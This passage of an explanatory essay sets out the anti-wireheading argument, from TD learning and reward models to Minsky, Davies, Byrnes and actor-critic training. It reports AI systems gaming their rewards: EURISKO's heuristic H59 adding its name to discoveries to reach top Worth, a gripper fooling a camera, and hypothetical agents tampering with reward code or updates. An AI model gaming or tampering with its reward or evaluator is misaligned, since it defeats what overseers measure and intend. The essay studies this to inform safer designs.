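# Why learned reward predictors resist voluntary control: the anti-wireheading argument for reward-based agents

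## What are reward, reward predictors and wireheading?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Many such systems also learn to predict the reward and use the predictions to choose what to do next, because the reward itself often comes too late to guide the choice. On one view, the brains of people and other animals work in much the same way. An agent that could set its own predictions at will would have no need to seek actual rewards, because it could make any idea look excellent just by deciding that it was. The anti-wireheading argument is that evolution left people and animals without such control for this reason, and that designers of AI systems should withhold it too. The argument draws on machine learning, neuroscience and evolutionary theory, which don't always use the same words for the same things.

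### An animal that digs or swims

*The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (Byrnes, 2024), part of a series on how the brain's learning algorithms bear on AI safety, gives the example of a small worm-like animal on the sea bed that can keep digging in the sand or swim somewhere else. Either choice affects its energy, salt balance, risk of injury and chances of mating. Evolution favors animals whose genes spread well, but that result arrives many generations too late to guide the choice, so the animal needs an estimate now.

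An animal doesn't have to estimate everything. Sugar on its taste receptors sets off an innate response, and so does an injury. Such a response is a ground-truth signal, meaning that it isn't learned and that it corrects the animal's estimates after the event. The reward is the number that learning pushes the animal to obtain more of. In the simplest case, the innate response to sugar is the reward. In *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes describes the human brain's reward function as a set of innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. For an AI system, a programmer can write the reward function. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for the moves in between.

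The predictor is the learned part that estimates how good a thought, plan or situation is. The planner is the part that comes up with options. Reinforcement learning textbooks call the predictor the value function or critic, and the planner the actor (Byrnes calls a broader version of the planner the Thought Generator). Suppose an animal's planner proposes more digging, which the predictor scores 6, and swimming, which it scores 4. The animal digs. If it then finds something sweet, the ground-truth signal raises the estimate for digging, and if it scrapes itself on a shell, the estimate goes down.

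### How the predictor learns

The sugar comes at the end of a long dig, and somehow the credit for it has to reach the beginning. If an agent only ever linked a reward to the action just before it, it would learn the last step of the chain and no more. Richard Sutton worked on this problem as a doctoral student in the 1980s, according to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence?*, when he was trying to turn mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning into a learning algorithm. His answer, temporal-difference learning, corrects each prediction by the one that follows it. The quantity that does the correcting is the temporal-difference error:

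δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present situation, s′ (read "s prime") is the next one, and V(s) and V(s′) are the predictor's estimates for them. The reward r arrives between the two. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The error δ (delta) is the difference between the predictor's estimate at s and the updated estimate one step later, r + γV(s′).

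Suppose the worm is digging in bare sand, with V(s) = 6. A moment later it reaches sand that smells of food, with V(s′) = 10. It has eaten nothing yet, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 6 = 3. The predictor changes its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for bare sand rises from 6 to 6.3. If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate rises to 6.57, then 6.81, and gradually approaches 9. If the new sand had been worse, with V(s′) = 5, the error would have been 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 and the estimate would have fallen to 5.85.

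The estimate for bare sand rose without any food being received, because a later estimate was higher. The predictor was therefore learning partly from its own output. Only the term r carries ground truth, and the rest of the formula depends on r being accurate at some later step. Brains may do something similar. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel errors of this kind.

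In the textbook version, V(s) estimates the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gets a reward of 5 at every step, forever, should estimate 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. Byrnes doubts that brains sum rewards this way. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, and he suspects that the brain's predictor is closer to guessing the next ground-truth signal, whenever it comes. He also thinks the difference matters little for the big picture, and it matters little here because in both versions an unlearned signal later corrects the predictor's learned guess.

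### Value functions and reward models

"Reward prediction" has a second meaning in language model training, which is easily confused with the first. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often train them from human feedback. For a language model, people rate or compare its answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. The reward model's output then serves as the reward while the language model trains.

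A reward model is also a learned predictor, but it predicts human approval, and its prediction is the reward used to train the language model. A value function predicts reward that has yet to arrive. Some training methods use both. For example, if the value function predicts a score of 0.6 halfway through an answer and the reward model gives the finished answer 0.8, the error is 0.2, ignoring discounting, and training raises the value function's estimate slightly.

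Suppose someone overwrites one of the two numbers with a 5. If it is the value function's estimate, the reward model still gives a score of 0.8, the error is −4.2, and training lowers the estimate again. If it is the reward model's score, the language model receives a reward of 5, and the value function correctly learns to predict higher rewards. The anti-wireheading argument is primarily about value functions, where overwriting produces only a false prediction of reward. It doesn't carry over to reward models without further argument, because overwriting a reward model's score changes the reward itself.

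### Valence is not pleasure

"Valence" usually means how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers's philosophical comparison of two theories of the subject, describes it as the good or bad aspect of desires, emotions and moods, and notes a growing opinion that it is the common currency of intuitive decisions. Byrnes uses the word more specifically, for the signal that determines whether the brain keeps the current thought. A thought with positive valence stays and may lead to action, while negative valence makes the brain drop the thought and look for another. On his account, the valence is usually just the predictor's guess, though innate circuits can override it.

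Byrnes gives the example of a person who is downstairs, feels cold and thinks of a cosy sweater upstairs. The thirty-second walk isn't especially pleasant, but the person keeps going because the thought "I'm getting my sweater" has positive valence all the way up the stairs. The pleasure and the ground truth come when the sweater is on. Conversely, someone doing algebra might consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and drop the idea. The idea had negative valence by Byrnes's definition, but hardly anyone would call it painful. *Valence series appendix A* treats pleasure as a separate signal, and a rather messy one, because learned predictions are among the inputs to an otherwise innate circuit.

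Valence in this sense belongs to thoughts, and one activity can appear in several thoughts. For the same person on the same evening, "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence while "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence.

### Voluntary control and wireheading

In this argument, voluntary control means the planner's ability to set a quantity directly by deciding to. People have this kind of control over their thumbs. Byrnes gives salivating and widening one's pupils as examples of things people cannot do on command, at least not in the way they move a thumb. Picturing a good meal may produce some saliva, but only indirectly, and the effect depends on the picture. The argument starts from the premise that the planner also lacks voluntary control over the predictor's output.

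Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as an agent manipulating how its reward is measured, at the expense of what the reward is meant to encourage. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats operated an electrode in their own brains. Everitt and colleagues use it for tampering with the program that computes the reward (the reward function) or with that program's output. Both definitions cover reward but not predictions of reward, so they are too narrow for an argument about predictors. Here, wireheading means raising the reward or its prediction directly instead of bringing about what that number is supposed to track.

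Reward hacking is getting high reward in any way the designer didn't intend. Reward tampering is interfering with the process that computes, delivers or learns from the reward. An agent that raises its score through an unintended strategy that the rules allow is hacking the reward without tampering with it. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Africa and Ting's example of reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping it. But the gripper also corrupted the information that a person used to judge it, and it isn't obvious why that shouldn't count as tampering with the measurement.

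### Four ways to raise a prediction without earning it

In the earlier example of the worm in bare sand, the predictor gives digging a 6. That number could rise legitimately, because the worm has moved to better sand or learned something true about this sand. It could also rise in four other ways.

The most direct route to wireheading is to edit the predictor. The planner decides that digging here is worth 100, and V(s) becomes 100. Food is no more likely to be in the sand than before, but the animal now chooses digging over every alternative that still has an unedited estimate. The anti-wireheading argument is chiefly about this route.

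A subtler way is to leave the predictor unchanged and feed it misleading thoughts or inputs. If the worm could imagine the smell of food, the predictor would return something near 10, which would be correct for a situation the worm isn't in. People can do this to some extent. The person who dwells on the resolution and keeps the smell of the gym out of mind has changed only the predictor's input. But this can't raise the estimate above the highest value the predictor would give to any input it could be fed. It also tends to stop working, because imaginary smells don't lead to food. The resulting prediction errors are negative, so the predictor learns to discount imaginary smells, provided they differ from real ones in some way it can detect.

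An agent can also tamper with the ground-truth signal, as in the case of the rat's electrode. Everitt and colleagues describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent might use it to write its own score. This kind of tampering doesn't require changing the predictor. If it delivers a reward of 5 at every step, ordinary temporal-difference learning raises the estimate to 50, which is accurate because the reward will keep coming for as long as the tampering lasts. But the tampering has broken the connection between the reward and food, or between the score and playing well.

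The last possibility is to interfere with the updates. Suppose digging in bare sand turns out well half the time, which should move the predictor towards 9, and badly the other half, which should move it towards 3. An estimate of 6 is right on average. With normal learning, a good outcome raises the estimate from 6 to 6.3, a bad one then lowers it to 5.97, and it stays close to 6. If an agent blocked every downward correction, the estimate would stay at 6.3, rise to 6.57 after the next good outcome and drift towards 9, without the agent ever setting it directly. Everitt and colleagues imagine a more extreme version, in which an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update to make its reward function always return the maximum. That agent targets the reward function rather than the predictor, but it also corrupts the channel that delivers corrections.

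The usual list of tampering methods leaves out editing the predictor. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), which takes its list from Everitt and his co-authors, has three entries: rewriting the reward function's code, influencing the users whose feedback trains a learned reward function, and manipulating the reward function's inputs. Each raises the reward the agent actually receives, and none edits V. That makes sense for the agents studied in this literature, which plan to collect as much reward as they can over time. Writing 100 next to a patch of bare sand brings such an agent no reward and may well make it dig less effectively. Editing the predictor appeals only to an agent that chooses its thoughts and actions by the prediction itself.

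## What is the anti-wireheading argument, and who has made it?

For an agent of this kind, the anti-wireheading argument runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses its thoughts and actions by a learned prediction of how good they are.
2. Its planner tries out many thoughts and actions, and learns to repeat whatever raises that prediction.
3. If the planner could set the prediction directly, doing so would raise it further than anything the agent could do in the world, and at less cost.
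4. An agent that sets its own prediction stops doing what the predictor was there to promote, such as finding food.
5. Therefore, a design that lasts has to deny the planner this control.

Marvin Minsky, Jim Davies and Steven Byrnes have each argued for parts of this, though not always the same parts.

Premise 2 doesn't require the worm to know that it has a predictor or to plan to fool it. The worm could discover such a control in the way babies partly learn to move their arms, by sending out commands more or less at random and finding out what happens. If one of those commands happened to raise the prediction, the thought that came with it would look excellent to the agent, which would hold on to that thought and return to it. Premise 3 is hard to dispute if the control exists, since digging for better sand takes the worm time and effort and a direct edit would take almost none.

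Premise 4 is easier to doubt, because a little control might be useful. Someone with a tax return to fill in might score the idea at −2 and keep dropping it. Raising the score to 1 for an hour would get the form done. But the agent has no obvious reason to stop at 1. Normally an agent stops doing something when the thought of carrying on scores badly, and here it can change that score too. Something other than the predictor could still impose a limit, such as an innate circuit that let the planner adjust a score by only a point or two. So the premises show that the planner can't have unlimited control, not that it must have none, though giving it none is the simplest way to prevent unlimited control.

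"A design that lasts" also means different things for animals and machines. Worms that are delighted with bare sand starve and leave fewer offspring, so natural selection removes the design, but somebody has to notice a fault like this in an AI system before it can be removed.

### Pleasure without accomplishment

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a version of the argument in *The Society of Mind* (1986). On a page headed "Self-knowledge is dangerous," he wrote that if people could deliberately take over their pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without succeeding at anything, and that this "would be the end of everything."

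He thought of pleasure as part of how people learn. Even a pleasant activity becomes boring after enough repetitions, and he argued that every learning machine needs similar protection, or it could get stuck doing one thing forever. He thought people are lucky that they find boredom hard to switch off. He suggested they would use more control if they had it, pointing to how readily they take to drugs and anything else that promises more pleasure than normal.

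Minsky thought two obstacles stood in the way of such meddling. People can't see much of what goes on in their own minds, and even if they could, they would have trouble changing the parts they might most want to change, such as the ideals they formed in infancy. He considered the second obstacle fortunate, because a person can reverse an ordinary change of mind that turns out badly, but someone who has changed the ideals they use to judge results may no longer see anything to reverse. The same problem arises with the tax return, where the agent has altered the score that would have led it to stop. Minsky was more tentative about why minds are so hard to see into, and only asked whether the danger of self-tampering might be the reason.

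More than twenty years later, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies stated the evolutionary part of the argument explicitly in his 2008 blog post *Controlling Pleasure*. His example is raking a lawn. A person rakes, sees that the lawn is done and feels pleasure, which makes them more likely to do similar things in future. Davies can't skip the raking and give himself a surge of pleasure just by deciding to, even though the last two steps happen entirely inside the brain and he can raise his hand or sing a song whenever he wants to.

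Davies then imagines a button on a person's chest that produces enormous pleasure with each press. Its owner would have little reason to accomplish anything and might press it all day. People who could produce the same pleasure by willing it probably wouldn't do much else either, so he concludes that evolution favored those who had to work for it. The system that grants pleasure, he writes, must lie outside the control of every decision-making system in the mind.

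Davies wouldn't have the button installed, because it doesn't fit his values. That is slightly at odds with his prediction about everyone else, although deciding whether to install a button is different from already having one. He also accepts that the brain's resistance to voluntary control is imperfect. He believes people who report joy from long meditation, and wonders whether they have rewired their brains to gain a little more control. Films and novels also produce real feelings about events that aren't happening. But people learn from stories, so evolution couldn't just make them immune to anything imaginary, and he calls the result a tricky balance.

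Both writers are concerned with pleasure, which in the lawn example is the reward itself. Someone who could feel pleasure at will would be tampering with the ground-truth signal, not the predictor. Tampering with either would leave the lawn unraked. But pleasure at will would tempt any agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can, while the argument about predictors applies only where premise 1 holds.

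### Tricks instead of commands

People do influence their own motivation, usually indirectly. In *The Conservative Self*, another page of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes getting bored and sleepy while working on a problem. He then imagined that a competitor he calls Professor Challenger was about to solve it, and an angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working for a while.

In *Emotional Exploitation*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky proposes a theory of how the trick worked. Sleep was starting to take over from a process in his mind that was attending to the problem. The fantasy set off anger, annoyance and fear, which somehow stopped him from falling asleep. In effect, he used one system to switch off another. He wouldn't have needed the fantasy about Challenger if he had been able to set his interest in the problem directly.

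In the terms used for the worm, Minsky fed his predictor a misleading thought. But he did get on with the problem, so raising a prediction by a trick isn't always wireheading. It is wireheading when the trick replaces the work instead of getting it done.

In a 2005 draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) also denies that people can simply command themselves to stick to a difficult goal. He reasons that circumstances change, and people's goals and priorities change with them. Kerr (2008), a blogger summarizing Minsky's views in *The Single Self idea keeps us from wasting time about difficult questions*, adds a more drastic reason. Direct self-control would be too dangerous, because a person would probably die if one part of the mind could take over the rest, and instinct has to be able to step in during emergencies.

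A mathematician who could order herself to ignore hunger and sleep might collapse while working on a genuine proof, so that danger doesn't depend on fake success. Minsky's work therefore gives two reasons why a mind might do better without direct control of its motivation. With such control, it could fake success, which is wireheading, or it could neglect needs such as food and sleep.

Byrnes claims only that people lack direct voluntary control over the predictor's output, not that they have no control over it. They can influence it indirectly because it depends on what they are thinking, which they can choose at least some of the time. On his view, they can't keep the same thought and choose a different score for it, so Minsky had to change the thought by adding a rival.

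### Two parts that learn from different signals

Byrnes explains the lack of voluntary control differently. He argues that the brain trains the planner and the predictors on different signals. Innate corrections teach the predictors to be accurate, while the planner learns to produce thoughts that have high valence.

Suppose that bare sand is actually worth 6 to the worm. The predictor's training then pushes its output towards 6. If the planner could directly control that output, the planner's training would push it to 100, or as high as it could go. No output would satisfy both. If the planner's training prevailed, the output would no longer predict anything. If the predictor's training prevailed, the output would stop responding to the planner's commands, and the planner would have no control in practice even though the connection remained. For reasons like these, Byrnes holds that there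 is a "strong presumption" against direct voluntary control.

This argument is more general than Minsky's or Davies's because it doesn't assume that voluntary control would be disastrous. It applies equally to a predictor that releases saliva to prepare the body for food, even though being able to salivate on command wouldn't make anyone starve. But being so general also makes it weaker support for the evolutionary story. If any two parts that learn from different signals tend to end up without direct control of each other, the planner's lack of control over valence may need no special explanation.

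It is also only a presumption. Circuits that respond to the blood's chemistry control breathing automatically, but people can override them for a minute or so before automatic control resumes. This shows that evolution can build a limited voluntary override, which premises 1 to 4 leave open, though it doesn't directly contradict Byrnes because breathing isn't a learned prediction.

Byrnes says something similar about learning. A person who unexpectedly wins a prize may end up feeling better about their own skill or about the lucky underwear they had on. The brain assigns credit by a fairly simple procedure that tends to favor whatever the person is thinking at the time, and the person doesn't choose the result. If that's right, people also lack direct control over the updates.

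### The heuristic that took credit

A version of the problem appeared in a computer program before anyone made these arguments. Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding more of them. As Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983), the program attached a number called Worth, between 0 and 1000, to the things it represented. For items in its own knowledge base, the number was meant to reflect how useful they had been. After spending some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons in a wargame and finding little, EURISKO cut the energy gun's Worth from 500 to 400.

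Other things being equal, EURISKO also preferred to run heuristics with higher Worth. Worth therefore worked roughly like a predictor, since it was a learned estimate of usefulness that guided later choices.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and looked at it closely, but at first they couldn't see what it was doing so well. Eventually they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

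H59 got a high rating by falsifying the record of who had discovered what, so that the normal process of giving credit rewarded it. It didn't write 999 into its own rating directly. This is closest to interfering with the updates. It took no foresight, because EURISKO produced new heuristics largely by modifying old ones, and this one happened to do something that the rating system rewarded. That is good support for the claim in premise 2 that trial and error is enough. We can't tell from one heuristic in one program how often such things happen, but Lenat says that this general type of trick was particularly difficult to prevent, so it probably wasn't a simple coding mistake.

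EURISKO's heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He therefore created a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. This put the conclusion of the anti-wireheading argument into practice, although Lenat gives it only a sentence in his account of H59. It also meant giving up part of the original idea, that the program could revise even its own control code. That may not have been a great loss, as Lenat reports that its attempts to do so always led to bugs.

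Protected code wouldn't have stopped everything that EURISKO did to score well. In the wargame, players designed fleets of spaceships, and a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and didn't affect the ship's fighting ability. Lenat weeded out the bad heuristics every morning, and the program's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982. Lenat thought that few of its findings applied to real naval design. The ships exploited the rules without altering them, which is reward hacking but not tampering, so keeping the evaluator out of the program's reach would not have prevented it.

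Bad changes don't always raise ratings, either. EURISKO created another heuristic, which was to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. Luckily, this heuristic was itself machine-made, and it was one of the first that EURISKO eliminated.

### Three claims that need different evidence

It is possible to accept part of the anti-wireheading argument and reject the rest, because people use it to support three separate claims.

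The descriptive claim is that people and animals have no direct voluntary control over the predictor's output. Davies's failure to will himself into pleasure is some evidence for this, but it is one person's introspection, and it concerns pleasure rather than the predictor's output. In a better test, researchers would ask people to make a dull task more attractive without thinking about a reward, a rival or anything else they weren't already thinking about, and would then look at their choices or at activity in the relevant parts of the brain. This would be difficult because people can't easily keep their thoughts from changing. But if someone could reliably make the task more attractive this way, that would refute the claim.

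The explanatory claim is that voluntary control over reward predictors is missing because wireheading is dangerous. Showing that the control is missing doesn't prove that this is the reason. People can't widen their pupils on command either, and nobody attributes that to the danger of wireheading. The control might be absent because one part of the mind would otherwise take over the rest, as in Kerr's summary of Minsky, or because of the cross-purposes that Byrnes describes, or because no mutation ever produced the necessary connection. Supporting the explanatory claim would require evidence that animals with more control over their predictors did worse, or would have done worse, because of it.

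The prescriptive claim is that designers should withhold such control from AI systems. Evidence for it has to come mainly from machines, by testing whether systems that can influence their own predictions or rewards exploit that ability, whether they then get worse at their jobs, and whether keeping the evaluator out of reach prevents this without serious drawbacks. H59 is early evidence of this kind. The prescriptive claim can be true even if the explanatory one is false, since Lenat had good reason to protect his rating system however animal brains evolved. The explanatory claim could also be true and the prescriptive one false, because a designer can inspect a system, reset it and limit its self-editing in ways evolution may never have tried.

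A designer also has to check that premise 1 is true of the system. Some AI systems use a value function only during training and then discard it, which leaves no prediction for the system to edit.

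## What goes wrong, step by step, when an agent can edit its own predictor?

If premise 1 is true of an agent, meaning that it chooses based on its predictions, ordinary reinforcement learning can turn a single lucky accident into a habit of wireheading.

### An accident that learning repeats

Take the worm again, and suppose that it values foraging at 5 and resting at 1. Its planner sometimes sends out commands at random. Most go to muscles, but a few stay inside the nervous system. One day, while the worm is foraging, an internal command happens to set the value of its next state to 100. No food arrives, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, the temporal-difference error is

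δ = 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

If the worm had instead wandered into sand that smelled of food, with a value of 10, the error would have been 9 − 5 = 4. The error doesn't record why the later estimate was high, so learning reinforces the edit about 21 times as strongly as it would have reinforced moving into that sand.

How much this changes the worm's behavior depends on how its planner learns. In a simple version, each act has a preference score, and learning adds a tenth of the error to the score of the act the planner just tried. The planner picks acts at random, but each extra point of score multiplies an act's odds by about 2.7. The smell of food adds 0.4 to a score, which multiplies the act's odds by about 1.5. The edit adds 8.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4,900. If the worm used to send that internal command once in a thousand moments, after a single trial it sends it about five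 times in six.

The predictor learns from the same error. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the state where the worm made the edit rises from 5 to 13.5, although food is no more likely there. States that lead to it then gain value too, so the worm learns to return to whatever it was doing when the accident happened. If it keeps making the edit from there, the estimate approaches 90 and the error falls toward zero. By the time the error is gone, the edit is a habit, although it is no longer being reinforced.

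Editing also makes it harder for the worm to stop. Right after an edit, its current state has a value of 100. If it goes back to foraging, where the next state is worth 5, the error is 4.5 − 100 = −95.5. If it repeats the edit, the error is 90 − 100 = −10. Both errors are negative, but learning pushes the planner away from foraging much harder than from editing. To get another error of 85, the worm would have to set the next value to about 206, so a planner that could choose the number would learn to choose larger and larger ones.

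The worm never worked out that a high prediction would be useful or pleasant. It also never considered whether to edit itself, whereas an agent that understood its own design might consider it and decide against it.

The example assumes that the planner can find the edit by chance. If the edit took ten particular commands in a row, with twenty to choose from each time, a random sequence would succeed about once in ten trillion tries. Trial and error would help only if some of the earlier commands raised the prediction by themselves. So a one-step edit is a real danger to a worm, but a long and complicated one probably isn't, unless something smarter than a worm searches for it.

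### Can ordinary learning undo the edits?

An edited prediction is false, and false predictions normally lead to errors that correct them, so learning might undo the damage. Whether it does depends on how often the agent receives the ground truth.

In the circuit that Byrnes describes in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, the correcting signal may not arrive often. As long as the situation stays the same and no innate circuit overrides the predictor's output, that output loops back as its own target. The error is then zero, whatever the output is, and the predictor learns nothing. Learning happens on the rare occasions when an innate circuit does override the output, so an edit the planner makes between overrides stays in place until the next one.

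A toy model, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature, gives a rough idea of the result. Let g be the true value of an option and V the predictor's estimate of it. At every step the planner adds a small amount e to the estimate. Ground truth arrives at a share p of the steps, and each time it does, learning closes a fraction α (the learning rate) of the gap between V and g. On average, the estimate changes at each step by

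e + αp(g − V)

When V is high enough, the correction cancels the edit and the estimate stops rising. Setting the change to zero gives

V = g + e/(αp)

With a true value of 5, a learning rate of 0.1 and an edit of 0.1 per step, the results are:

| Share of steps with ground truth (p) | Where the prediction settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 105 |
| 0 | It never settles |

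When p is 0, the estimate rises by 0.1 every step without limit, reaching 105 after a thousand steps. When p is 0.05, it takes about 140 steps to get halfway from 5 to 25.

Correction therefore limits the inflation but doesn't remove it. Even an agent that gets the truth at every step ends up with an estimate of 6 instead of 5, because it keeps making new edits. Halving p has the same effect on the final excess as doubling the size of the edits.

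A higher learning rate would help. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the prediction settles at 9 instead of 25. But a predictor that moves halfway to every new outcome is also strongly affected by chance. If foraging yields a reward of 10 half the time and nothing the other half, three good finds in a row would raise the fast learner's estimate from 5 to about 9.4, and the slow learner's only to about 6.4.

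The agent's own behavior also affects p. If a worm spent more time on edited predictions and less time testing them, p might halve from 0.05 to 0.025, and the worm's estimate would then settle at 45. An innate circuit could raise p by treating the absence of an expected event as ground truth. Byrnes gives an example from a book by David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school. Burns's drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. Byrnes thinks Burns's predictors kept signaling for full-strength fear until a circuit in his brainstem overrode them because nothing was happening, and that the override corrected the predictors. He admits this is speculative. If he is right, brains can keep p above zero even without feedback from the outside world, though correcting a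 false prediction this way can take many minutes.

The toy model may also overstate how well correction works in practice. It assumes small edits of a fixed size, but the worm's command set the value to 100. If the ground truth then pulls the estimate down to 90.5, the next command resets it to 100. Even edits that start small are unlikely to stay that way, because learning reinforces editing.

A textbook predictor has a further problem because it learns partly from its own next estimate, whereas the toy model assumes that the ground truth, when it comes, gives the whole answer. Suppose the worm gets a reward of 0.5 at every step, so that the correct value, with γ = 0.9, is 5. If the planner adds 0.1 to all of the estimates at every step, they settle at 15, because the inflated estimates for later states keep raising the estimates for earlier ones. The toy model would put them at 6, since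 the worm gets an accurate reward every time. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.05, the correct value is still 5, but the estimates settle at 105, because 1 − γ has in effect taken the place of p.

### When does a false prediction do harm?

If an agent's values are all too high by the same amount, even a large one, its behavior doesn't change because its order of preference stays the same (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). If the worm adds 20 to its values for both foraging and resting, they become 25 and 21, and it still forages.

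This holds for an agent that compares its options and takes the best, but not for one that considers one thought at a time and keeps any that scores above zero. In his series *Valence*, Byrnes describes people as roughly the second kind. Suppose the worm sometimes thinks of swimming towards a predator, and its predictor correctly scores that idea at −8. If the worm adds 20 to every score, the idea scores 12, and the worm acts on it unless something else occurs to it first.

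| | Accurate values | 20 added to everything | 20 added to resting only | Everything at a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 5 | 25 | 5 | 100 |
| Rest | 1 | 21 | 21 | 100 |
| Swim towards a predator | −8 | 12 | −8 | 100 |
| Agent that takes the highest score | Forages | Forages | Rests | Picks arbitrarily |
| Agent that keeps any thought above zero | Forages or rests | Does whatever occurs to it first | Forages or rests | Does whatever occurs to it first |

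The two agents are vulnerable to different edits. Adding 20 to the predicted reward for resting makes the agent that compares options rest instead of forage, because resting now has the higher prediction. The edit makes no difference in this example to the agent that keeps any positive thought, since it was already willing to rest.

Adding the same amount to every option's value can mislead even an agent that compares its options, if they take different amounts of time. Suppose a patch of sand worth 5 is one step away and a patch worth 10 is five steps away. With γ = 0.9, the near patch is worth 4.5 now and the far one about 5.9, so the worm should go to the far one. If 20 is added to both values, the patches are worth 22.5 and about 17.7 now, so the worm goes to the near one. Discounting shrinks the false 20 too, and shrinks it more for the patch that takes longer to reach.

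Small selective edits can change the agent's choice. Resting overtakes foraging once its estimate rises by more than 4. By the formula above, with a learning rate of 0.1 and ground truth arriving at one step in twenty, an edit of just over 0.02 per step is enough. If ground truth arrived at every step, the edit would have to be just over 0.4 per step.

The planner can end up preferring resting even if it doesn't favor it. Suppose it adds the same 0.1 per step to the estimates for both options. The foraging estimate is checked against an actual outcome at half of the steps, because the worm either finds food or doesn't, while the resting estimate is checked at only one step in twenty. Foraging then settles at 7 and resting at 21. Adding the same amount to both estimates has produced a strong preference for the option that is checked less often. This may be the most common form of the problem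 in practice, because there is no reason to expect every option to be tested equally often.

Finally, the estimates may reach a maximum, since neurons can fire only so fast and a designer may cap a program's estimates. Once every estimate is at a ceiling of 100, the agent has no basis for choosing among its options and has trouble learning. Without a reward, every move between states gives an error of 90 − 100 = −10, whichever act the planner tried. Finding food worth 5 would still stand out, with an error of −5, but the worm could no longer learn that the smell of food, or anything else, leads to food.

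### Inflation without editing

The best evidence that inflated predictions harm real agents comes from systems that could not edit their predictions. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. In each situation, DQN estimates the value of every available action and, with no separate planner, usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It also uses the highest estimate for the next situation as part of the target it learns from.

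That second use leads the program to overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, but the program estimates them at 6 and 4. The estimates are right on average, but the program learns from the higher one, 6. The overestimate generally grows with the number of actions. If ten actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.8 too high on average. The next round of learning then builds on that error.

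The researchers compared DQN's estimates in six games with the rewards that its best learned policy earned. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games where the problem was extreme, the program's scores dropped when the overestimation began. The researchers then used one set of network weights to choose the action for the learning target and an older copy to estimate that action's value. This made the estimates more accurate and led to much higher scores in several games.

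DQN's overestimates show that an agent's predictions can become inflated even if it never edits its predictor. This isn't wireheading, since DQN had no action that raised its estimates directly. But an agent that picks the highest of many imperfect estimates will tend to pick ones that are too high. DQN's errors also differed from one action to another, and learning spread them to other situations, so they had the effect of selective edits.

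### How actor-critic training keeps the two apart

Many AI systems have a separate planner (the actor) and predictor (the critic). In the standard algorithms, training changes the actor to raise the score the critic gives, while holding the critic fixed. Training changes the critic only to make its predictions more accurate.

A clear example is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). It learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, such as driving a car and walking, with the same settings for all of them. The actor, μ, is a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs an action, usually forces to apply at the joints. The critic, Q, is another network that takes in the situation and the action and estimates the total discounted reward that will follow.

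To train the critic, DDPG looks at what happened after an action and calculates a target,

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

where Q′ and μ′ are copies of the two networks that lag behind the originals. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. To train the actor, it works out how the critic's score would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor so that its action moves in the better direction. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a guide to the algorithm, spells out that this step changes only the actor's parameters (the numbers inside the network that learning adjusts) and treats the critic's as constants.

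A very small critic shows why that matters. Suppose the worm has to choose a digging depth a, in centimeters, and its critic estimates the value as

Q = b − (a − 2)²

where b is a number that the critic has learned. At present b is 5 and the worm digs to 1 cm, so Q is 4. There are two ways to make Q larger. The worm can dig closer to 2 cm, or something can increase b. DDPG's actor training does only the former. With a step size of 0.1, the depth moves from 1 to 1.2 cm, which raises Q to 4.36, and further steps take the depth towards 2 cm and Q towards 5. Then there is nothing left to gain. The critic changes b only if digging turns out to pay more or less than it predicted.

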